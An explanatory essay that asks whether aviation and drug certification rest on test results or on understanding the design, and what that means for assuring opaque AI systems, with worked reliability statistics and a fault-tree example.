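# How much aviation and pharmaceutical certification depends on understanding the design

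## The claim that aircraft and drugs are trusted because they were tested

Certification is a public authority's finding that a product meets the rules for its use. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner until an aviation authority has certified it. A company may not sell a new medicine until a drug authority has made a similar finding, which the law calls approval. Both systems developed in the twentieth century, largely in response to crashes and poisonings, and most people now board a plane or swallow a tablet without hesitation.

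Because of that everyday trust, people often cite the two systems as a comparison when they argue about artificial intelligence. Developers train the most capable AI systems instead of writing them line by line. They set up a large network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the network's output scores well. The result is an opaque AI system, meaning a trained model whose behaviour nobody can currently derive from a readable design. A common argument for relying on such a system once it passes its tests is that people already rely on aircraft and drugs on exactly those terms. Whether they do depends on what an applicant has to show before certification, and on how much of that is test results.

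### What the two authorities approve

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Its central decision about a new airliner is whether to issue a type certificate, which covers the drawings, specifications and operating limits that define the design of every aircraft of that type. Separate certificates cover the factory's production system and each aircraft it builds. Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA must find that the product is properly designed and manufactured, and that it performs properly. US law lists these as separate findings, so the FAA cannot certify a type on performance alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does the corresponding work in the EU.

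The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for the US market. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency evaluates most new medicines and the European Commission authorises them. Each approval covers a specific product, made by specified methods at specified sites, for the uses on its label. Another company that wants to sell the same tablet needs its own approval, and the original company needs a further approval to add a new use to the label.

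The FDA also regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses disease, so it already judges some AI products. It is still working out how to judge devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August 2026 it asked for public comment on these devices, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### The argument and the people who have made it

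In its strongest form, the argument is that people reasonably trust drugs and aircraft because they did well in hard tests. Regulators approve drugs such as lithium even though nobody can say how they work, and passengers fly in airliners whose control systems they could not describe. On this view, an AI system that does well in equally hard tests has earned equal trust, and requiring an explanation of its inner workings as well would hold it to a standard that those drugs and airliners never had to meet.

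The argument relies on black-box testing, which means judging a thing by what it does with chosen inputs, without looking inside. An example is typing sums with known answers into a pocket calculator.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the drug half of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) responds to critics who wanted doctors to avoid AI systems that cannot explain their findings. London replies that doctors have always used treatments they could not fully explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, London writes, "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important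 task".

London also argues that theories about how a treatment works are often wrong, and that patients have suffered when doctors trusted them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Investigators gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. On this record, a good explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works. If a hospital insists on an explanation and chooses a readable system over a more accurate opaque one,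 some patients go undiagnosed, which is why London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

One of the paper's cases both supports this argument and shows its limits. Rich Caruana and colleagues had found that a neural network was more accurate than the alternatives at estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of death, yet it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care was keeping them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues that the network was right about who dies under standard practice, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care. The remedy is to validate a system for one specific decision and use it only for that decision. This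 is a fair reply, but somebody had to know why the asthmatic patients survived to notice the mismatch, since a higher accuracy score on the same hospital records would not have revealed it.

London accepts testing in place of understanding only where knowledge of causes is missing. Even there, London calls for tests on several datasets drawn from varied settings, trials against current standard care, regular audits after deployment, and a stated list of permitted uses like the one on a drug label. The contrasting example is structural engineering, where engineers who design a bridge know the loads, the materials and the tolerances, can calculate how the structure will behave, and can give the reason for each decision. London accepts that explanation is a sound basis for trust in a field like that. An airliner has far more in common with a bridge than with a drug like lithium, so the paper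 doesn't support the aircraft half of the popular argument.

Other versions of the claim are more tentative. MIT's *What to Do about AI in Health?* reports on a conference held in December 2023 by the university's Jameel Clinic, a centre for machine learning in health, for about 100 academics, regulators and industry experts. It starts from the fact that the FDA does not require an understanding of a drug's mechanism, and says that "this acceptance of results without explanation" raises the question of whether a safe and effective black-box model must be fully explained to win approval. The question comes from the article's writer, Alex Ouyang. The conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, so the comparison is not attributed to any named regulator or scientist.

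The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* examined the published arguments on both sides. It found a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not an equally good case against all medical AI tools that lack an explanation.

### The 2026 debate over an "FDA for AI"

In 2026 the comparison entered US politics, in a debate over whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, should need government clearance before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order under which AI systems that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked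 the plan to worries about cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

The plan was soon scaled back. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the draft order President Trump was due to sign on 21 May was already voluntary, and that he postponed it anyway, saying it "could have been a blocker". He signed an order on 2 June (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlighted a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

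A month later Sriram Krishnan, who had been the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*), made the refusal explicit. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on 3 July. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes him objecting to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Yet officials were already deciding which models could be released without such an agency, having forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and held up an OpenAI release weeks earlier.

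The idea came back in October, when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, said on a podcast that nobody can invent a drug and just put it on the market. He said the maker has to convince the FDA first, which costs about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face a requirement at least as strict. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Another Chinese outlet, 虎嗅网, in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), traced his interest to a closed briefing for US senators and described the aim as independent assessment before release, so that companies would no longer judge their own products.

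Participants in the debate say little about what a developer would have to hand over. Hassett uses the phrase "proven safe" without specifying what evidence would prove it. Krishnan complains about lawyers and delay, and Hinton's reported remarks are mostly about who carries the burden of proof and what it costs. Görgen objects that the draft order would have given classified testing to the National Security Agency, whereas the FDA is a civilian body that consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be taken to court.

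*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, is most relevant here where it asks what safety means, who defines it and how long the proof takes. Most of the article is about the harm done by delay. The FDA approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, three years after Europe had it, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article also points out that companies design and test a pill for a specific use, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. London's remedy of validating a system for one decision and using it only for that decision can't be applied to such a model.

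Leaving the required evidence unspecified matters because the FDA comparison can support different demands. Someone who thinks drug approval means good trial results will take "an FDA for AI" as a call for harder tests. But a drug application must also describe the product and how the company makes it, and the developer of an opaque AI system might be unable to provide an equivalent description.

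### Which knowledge is missing, and who is missing it

*Mystery Medicine*, a short 2019 post by Brooksbank on a law journal's site, suggests that medicine could accept unexplained AI as it accepts lithium: "We know that these drugs work, even if we don't know how". Yet a few paragraphs earlier, it notes that the FDA's review methods "generally rely on knowing how the thing under review works". Both statements are defensible because "knowing how it works" can mean several different things.

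Design understanding here means any of four kinds of knowledge about a product, which a loaf of bread can illustrate. Composition is what the product is made of, which for bread is flour, water, salt and yeast. Purpose is why each part is there. The yeast is there to raise the dough, and the salt is mainly for flavour. Mechanism is how the product produces its effects. Living yeast feeds on sugars and gives off gas, which the stretchy dough traps. Process is how somebody makes the product, including how long the dough rests and how hot the oven is.

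A person can have some of these without the others. A baker in 1750 knew what went into the dough, why it went in and how to turn it into bread, but not that the leaven was alive. Similarly, the makers of lithium tablets know exactly which substance is in the tablet, why they added each of the other ingredients and how to make the next batch match the last. They do not fully know how lithium works, which is a real gap, but calling the drug a "black box" greatly overstates it.

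The popular argument also fails to distinguish between three groups who might understand the design: users, regulators and makers. Airline passengers, who are users, know next to nothing about flight controls, but they rely on people who do, so their ignorance is not evidence of how the aircraft was certified. The regulator's specialists usually know a design less well than the company that produced it. They work from the company's analyses, which they can question and send back. Somebody at the company must therefore understand the product well enough to write the analyses and answer the questions.

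Even the makers of an opaque AI system don't fully understand it. London writes that the designers understand the network's architecture and the procedure that trained it, but the resulting model can be inscrutable to them too. They know the process, and they know the composition only in the sense that they have a very long list of numbers. They largely lack knowledge of purpose and mechanism, because no person chose what each number is for. The airline passenger's ignorance is therefore a poor precedent, because the aircraft's maker did not share it. Lithium is a better one, because the manufacturer and the regulator, like the patient, don't know the mechanism. But in place of that knowledge they had evidence about a single, fully identified substance, given to people for a stated use.

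## Working out how much testing alone can prove

A product that has passed every test can still fail, because tests cover only a sample of the conditions it will meet in use. The remaining doubt depends mainly on how much testing the product has been through without failing, and we can calculate it with simple arithmetic. The required testing is manageable for most drug trials, but for the worst failures of an airliner it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

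### What a clean record proves

If a system fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of r times per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A pump that fails this way once every 100 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 100 hours without failing and a 5% chance of running for 300.

A tester can reverse this reasoning to put a limit on the failure rate from a test result. If a pump has run for 300 hours without failing, then either its failure rate is below one in 100 hours or the tester has seen something that happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians say the tester has 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 hours. In general, exp(−rT) equals 0.05 when rT is about 3, so 95% confidence in a rate below r takes 3/r failure-free hours, and 99% confidence takes 4.6/r. If one failure occurs during the test,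 95% confidence takes about 4.7/r hours of testing instead of 3/r.

A catastrophic failure condition is a failure that would prevent an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing. Aircraft designers aim for no more than about one per billion flight hours, a rate so low that they expect none in the combined working lives of all aircraft of the type. For that rate, the formula gives three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

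In a recent test programme, Boeing's three 737-10 test aircraft made 976 flights and spent a little over 2,060 hours in the air, according to *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). Even if all those hours counted as a clean random sample, they would support a claim of less than one catastrophic failure in about 690 hours. Meeting the target would take nearly one and a half million times as much flying. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) reports that the larger 777-9 had flown more than 4,800 hours with half its certification testing done, which hardly changes the comparison.

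Flight tests serve a different purpose, which is to show that an aircraft meets specific requirements. For the Boeing 737 MAX 10, crews braked on wet runways, made stops at maximum energy and checked that people could hear the lavatory smoke detector. When Boeing announced in July 2026 that certification flight testing was 100% complete, its system safety assessments, which analyse how each system could fail and what would follow, were 32% complete. These percentages give little indication of how the total effort was divided, but they show that Boeing still had a lot to prove after the last test flight. The FAA certified the aircraft in October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

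### The search for a shortcut

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the obvious ways around this problem and concluded that none of them worked (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

They were writing about software, which doesn't wear out. A bug is there from the first day, and in principle the same inputs trigger it every time. A failure rate still makes sense because the inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows when the next one that triggers a bug will arrive.

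They started with life testing, a form of black-box testing in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when each one fails. They set the requirement at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is ten billion hours divided by the number of copies on test.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
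|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that stops at the first failure is also a poor one. If engineers set it to reject only 5% of good systems, it would pass a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. To cut that error to about 1%, they would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that these systems cost so much that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

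Reliability-growth models still require impractically long tests. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again, and a statistical model extrapolates from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about three failures per million billion inputs. On the fitted trend, reaching that rate would require removing 23 bugs, and the last would take 340,000 years to find. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend would continue far beyond the observed data.

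Testing finds the frequent bugs first, so rare ones can remain. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious approach for safety-critical software is to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count of failure-free hours from zero.

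The remaining hope was redundancy. If three teams each write a version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs, the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Under that assumption, engineers could establish an extremely low failure rate by testing each version to a fairly modest standard.

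All of this assumes that failures are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in that hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood gives two reasons. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Redundant versions bring some improvement, but nobody can say how much in a given case without measuring how often they fail together.

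Measuring how often versions fail together again requires too much testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about 1/300 of its true value.

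Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar warning in the same year, using a different argument. If a tester knows nothing about a system's failure rate and treats every possible rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of repeating its failure-free run, even if that run lasted a billion hours, and only a 9% chance of lasting ten times as long again.

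Butler and Finelli wrote that their result "leaves us in a terrible bind". Engineers could either accept much less reliable systems or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment. Western aviation regulators chose the second option for design faults. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain that these regulators ask the developer to show that it followed high-quality practices, rather than to demonstrate statistically that the software is free enough of such faults.

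### Where testing alone can be enough

Statistical testing works well when the target is modest and each test is quick. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has software that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. To have 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, engineers need about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. They ran a test on that scale. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that millions of tests are now practical for much of the small software inside machines, and that engineers can sometimes try every possible input. Ashmore's example of 4.61 million tests is enough to show, with 99% confidence, fewer than one failure per million demands. But a program that runs continuously has to meet a limit on failures per hour, and showing fewer than one failure per million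 hours with the same confidence would take 4.61 million hours of testing.

Even a very long failure-free record is evidence of reliability only under strict conditions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The formula for estimating reliability from those hours applies only if the testers detected every failure and the new product will receive exactly the same mix of inputs as the old one. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old product but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its long record.

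Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Even the results of pure black-box testing therefore mean little unless someone knows enough about the system's design and surroundings to say which differences between the test and real use could matter.

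### The same arithmetic in a drug trial

In a drug trial, testing is measured in patients rather than hours. If a drug causes a particular harm in a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is very close to exp(−pn) when p is small. This leads to what medical statisticians call the rule of three. If no cases appear among 3,000 patients, then with 95% confidence the harm affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000.

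Regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan have agreed on how many people should take a new medicine before approval, if it is meant for long-term use against a condition that doesn't threaten life. Under their guideline, ICH E1, published in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), regulators expect about 1,500 people in total, including those who take the drug only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, then under the guideline there is "reasonable assurance" that no more than 3% of patients would have one in a year, which again follows from the rule of three.

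According to the guideline, trials of this size aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Among 1,500 patients, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of appearing at least once. One that affects 1 in 10,000 has about a 14% chance, so doctors may not see it until after approval. Even when a case appears, investigators may not recognise that the drug caused it, because many harms also occur in people who never took the drug. They need a comparison group to tell the difference.

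The drug target is measured per patient and the aircraft target per flight hour. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients during a year of treatment occurs about once in nine million hours of use, so the aircraft target of one in a billion flight hours is roughly a hundred times stricter, rather than the million times obtained by ignoring the units. Trials also accumulate hours much faster, because many patients can take the drug at the same time. The 100 people who take a drug for a year contribute about 877,000 hours, more than 400 times the flying in the 737-10 programme. A drug company can therefore reach its target by observation, while an aircraft manufacturer's test flying falls short by a factor of more than a million. The stakes also differ, since one catastrophic failure can kill everyone on board, whereas a regulator can accept a known harm from a drug if the benefit is large enough.

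Regulators may want more patients or longer trials than ICH E1 recommends if animal studies suggest that harm could develop late, if drugs with a related chemical structure have caused late harm, or if the way the drug moves through the body has led to such harm before. How much testing is enough therefore depends partly on what the company and the regulator already know about the drug.

### How design knowledge makes a test go further

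The even odds that Littlewood and Strigini calculated apply to a tester who knows only the system's test record. An assessor who has also examined the design can use Bayesian inference, a rule for updating a stated degree of belief as evidence comes in, to combine that knowledge with the test results.

Stating the belief is the difficult part, because a standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify such a detailed list. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others developed, needs much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 95% sure that this system contains no faults." The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic forecast.

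Suppose the system has run for n hours without failing, and the assessor wants to know its chance of surviving another 10n. There is a 5% chance that the system contains faults, and the method has to assume a failure rate for that case. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would barely reduce the chance of survival, so the most pessimistic choice lies in between. Even with that choice, the system has about a 96% chance of surviving the next 10n hours, whereas a tester with no prior knowledge could claim only 9%.

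In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the gain from prior confidence at roughly tenfold. With 95% prior confidence that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. The gain varies with the claim. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, reaching 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than that target would still need 69 million miles, about a quarter as many.

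Most of the 96% in the worked example comes from the assessor's initial 95% confidence that the system has no faults. That confidence alone implies at least a 95% chance that the system will never fail because of a fault. The n hours of failure-free testing add about one percentage point. If the assessor had started at 50%, the same test record would support a forecast of only about 60%.

### Extending the claim year by year

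Even with a tenfold gain, a billion-hour claim needs 100 million hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody needs the whole claim on the first day. In its first year, a new type has only a few aircraft in service, which might fly 100,000 hours in total. With the prior confidence in place, 10,000 hours of testing would support a claim covering that first year. If the year passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours add to the evidence and support a larger claim for the second year, when more aircraft are flying. Engineers call this bootstrapping. Bishop and colleagues calculate how many more flight hours the evidence supports at each stage. They show that a fast-growing fleet flies those hours sooner, so a regulator could limit the risk by limiting how quickly the fleet grows.

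The method assumes that the future will resemble the past. A software update, a new kind of route, a security weakness or data that slowly builds up in a computer's memory could each break that assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a 2026 study of self-driving vehicles, calculates how much confidence an old record adds when conditions change. In its example, a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in the new conditions without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence from 84% to only about 90%. More scenarios from the old conditions would add little, because the assessor's starting assumptions help to set the limit.

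Most of these calculations also treat each test as independent of the last. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, as clean tests accumulate, a cautious assessor's confidence can rise, peak and then fall towards zero. A possible explanation is that the assessor would also see a very long clean run if the tests kept repeating one another. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that this fall doesn't happen if the assessor has grounds to think that the system might contain no faults. Its example is a reactor protection system simple enough for that to be believable.

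Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, because the first users then take part in an experiment whose risk nobody has established. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts the method when justified prior confidence supports it. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethically acceptable because the estimate stays within a tolerable limit from the first day and then falls. Their argument holds as long as the prior confidence is justified. If an assessor puts that confidence at 95% when it should be 50%, early passengers face a risk that nobody agreed to.

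### Where the prior confidence comes from

Assessors base their prior confidence on how engineers designed and built the system. They check whether the engineers found the hazards, wrote requirements that deal with them, and verified that the finished product meets those requirements. Much of this is hard for a trained AI system, and Bishop and colleagues warn that machine learning undermines the established methods of checking software against its requirements.

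Even for conventional software, nobody has measured the 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a subjective probability and use it as an illustration. Measuring it would require a large group of systems that had all passed the same kind of examination, each with a service record long enough to reveal its rare faults. Littlewood found surprisingly little evidence of how reliable software is when developers follow a given process. Littlewood writes that good practice is necessary for extremely reliable software, but "there is no evidence that it is sufficient".

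Experts who weigh the evidence sometimes settle for a weaker reliability claim than they wanted. At Sizewell B, the original requirement for the shutdown software was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and a very large computer analysis of the code, but they agreed that together it supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. That proved acceptable after engineers reassessed the safety of the whole plant.

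The best support for such judgements has come after the aircraft entered service. Littlewood points out that the service records of recent airliners confirmed what their engineers had claimed before the aircraft carried passengers. But engineers who were no less competent built the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996 because of a software fault.

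## Analysing how an aircraft system can fail, with the 737 MAX as the example

An airliner's system safety assessment, the analysis of how its systems could fail, supplies much of the prior confidence that flight testing can't. The main US rule for this assessment on large airliners is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which applies to nearly all equipment on board, including the autopilot, instruments and engine installation.

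The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way to comply. Two industry guides from SAE International give more detail. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) covers the development process, and *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023) covers the methods of analysis. Under the circular, applicants analyse the design to show that dangerous failures are rare enough, and add ground, flight or simulator tests "where necessary" to confirm what a failure would do.

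### From a list of functions to a target

The manufacturer first defines the system, its boundaries and its functions. In the functional hazard assessment, engineers then ask what would happen if the system stopped performing each function, performed it wrongly or performed it when it should not. For example, if the airspeed display goes blank, pilots notice at once and have a drill for it. A believable wrong airspeed is worse, because they may slow down until the wing no longer produces enough lift. Testing a working display would reveal neither problem, so engineers have to find them by thinking about what the display is for.

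Engineers ask these questions about the whole aircraft and again about each system. The answers for the whole aircraft don't depend on the design. Losing all braking, for example, is dangerous whatever the brakes are made of. Because the answers for each system do depend on its design, engineers have to examine how the parts connect. The FAA warns that several individually minor failures can be catastrophic in combination.

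This stage doesn't always require detailed knowledge of what is inside a component. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and missing warnings. An engineer can therefore grade the effects of these failures without being able to read the code, although showing that the failures are rare enough is much harder.

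Each failure condition gets a grade based on its worst effect. The grade limits how often the condition may occur and sets the starting point for the design assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
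| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

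The billion-hour figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They wanted the new aircraft to have less than one accident from system faults per ten million hours. Checking the combined rate for all hazards turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share of the limit, which is one per billion hours.

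Neither the tenth nor the 100 was measured. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable record in service, and treats it as an aid to judgement. If experience shows that a failure can happen, an applicant can't dismiss it by calculating a lower rate than that.

Under a separate requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that condition is. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight and then show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Applicants can avoid this only by persuading the FAA that a failure is so physically implausible that no experienced person would expect it, and they may not use probabilities to make that case.

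### A small fault tree

Engineers use two kinds of analysis to check a design against its target. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start with the parts and work out what happens when each one fails. In a fault tree, they start with the dangerous event and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, adding their probabilities gives a close approximation of the event's probability. Engineers can multiply the probabilities of two failures that must happen together, provided that the failures are independent.

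Consider an invented system that automatically pushes an aircraft's nose down when two sensors both report that the nose is too high. A computer sends the command, and a separate monitor blocks it if it looks wrong. Suppose that an unwanted command would be catastrophic, that every flight lasts an hour and that everything works at take-off.

Each sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that both do so on the same flight is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. The computer sends a false command once in 50,000 hours, and the monitor fails once in 100,000, so the two fail together once in five billion. Either pair of failures is enough to cause the unwanted command, so the total probability is the sum of the two, about one in 3.3 billion, which meets the target.

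Now suppose that one sensor failure in every 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, a shared power supply or a mechanic who miscalibrates both. The sensors then fail together once in ten million hours. The system misses its target by a factor of 100, although each sensor is as reliable as before. The system would meet its target only if fewer than about one sensor failure in 14,000 had a shared cause. Nobody could establish that by watching sensors fail, because a single sensor would take over a billion hours to produce 14,000 failures.

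Engineers therefore look for shared causes in the design. They go through the aircraft zone by zone to see which parts sit close together. They consider outside events, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or leaking fluid, that could damage several systems at once. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three of its redundant hydraulic systems when fragments from a burst disc in its tail engine cut the lines. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent.

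Failures can also go unnoticed between checks. If the monitor in the example can fail without warning and mechanics check it only every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to one in 1,000 just before each check and averages half that. Multiplying this by the computer's failure rate gives an unwanted command about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. A self-test before every flight would fix this. Scheduled checks that a safety assessment relies on can become a legal condition of the aircraft's certification.

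The FAA acknowledges that the analysis has limits. Component failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate predictions, so it expects applicants to allow for the uncertainty. It also exempts some equipment from the probability requirements, including certain evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate how often one would go wrong. It accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment instead. For a simple, conventional system, an applicant can sometimes rely on the service record of a similar one, but has to show that the designs and operating conditions are similar. With a complex system, showing this usually requires access to all the design data for the older system.

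### Why random failures get a probability and design mistakes get a level

A fault tree needs a failure rate for each part. Engineers can estimate that rate when thousands of similar valves or sensors have worn out or broken in service. A design mistake, such as a reversed sign in the software, has no comparable record, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing would take far too long to provide one.

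Engineers can test every case of a simple device or inspect its whole design. With a complex system that interacts with others, they may not be able to list every state it could be in. The FAA therefore lets them rely on development assurance, which is planned and recorded work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The more serious the possible effect of an error, the more rigorous this work has to be. Level A requires the most rigorous work, but it doesn't come with a measured failure rate.

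ARP4754B and ARP4761A assign levels separately to a function and to the software and hardware that carry it out, and Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* notes that the latest revision of ARP4761A has an appendix on assigning both. A function whose failure could be catastrophic normally starts at level A. If two independent functions must both fail to cause the catastrophe, the guides can allow the manufacturer to develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. To use these lower levels, the manufacturer must show that the same mistake is unlikely in both functions, so its engineers have to know how each one works and where its requirements came from.

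### What the wing, bird and fan-blade tests add

The tests the public sees on film mostly concern structures and engines, which have their own rules. In the best-known test, engineers fix a complete airframe in a rig and bend the wings upwards with hydraulic jacks. US rules define the limit load as the greatest load expected in service, and the structure must carry 1.5 times that load for three seconds without failing. In a 1995 test, the wing of Boeing's 777 broke at about 1.54 times the limit load, very close to its engineers' prediction.

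Engineers have to calculate the greatest load they expect an aircraft to meet. They work through combinations of speed, weight, altitude, fuel, gusts and manoeuvres, and the worst combination for the wing root may differ from the worst one for the tip. They choose a few critical cases to test and compare the measured strains with those their model predicted. If the two agree, they use the model for the cases they didn't test. US rules accept structural analysis alone only where experience has shown that the method is reliable for that kind of structure.

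Much of the evidence for certifying an aircraft can come from calculations, as it did for the Airbus A380. In a 2006 test, an A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, just short of the requirement, exposing a weakness that the calculations had missed. Airbus strengthened the wing and used the test measurements to refine its calculations, which then supported certification without a second full test to destruction. The test could support the stronger wing only because the engineers understood why the first one had broken.

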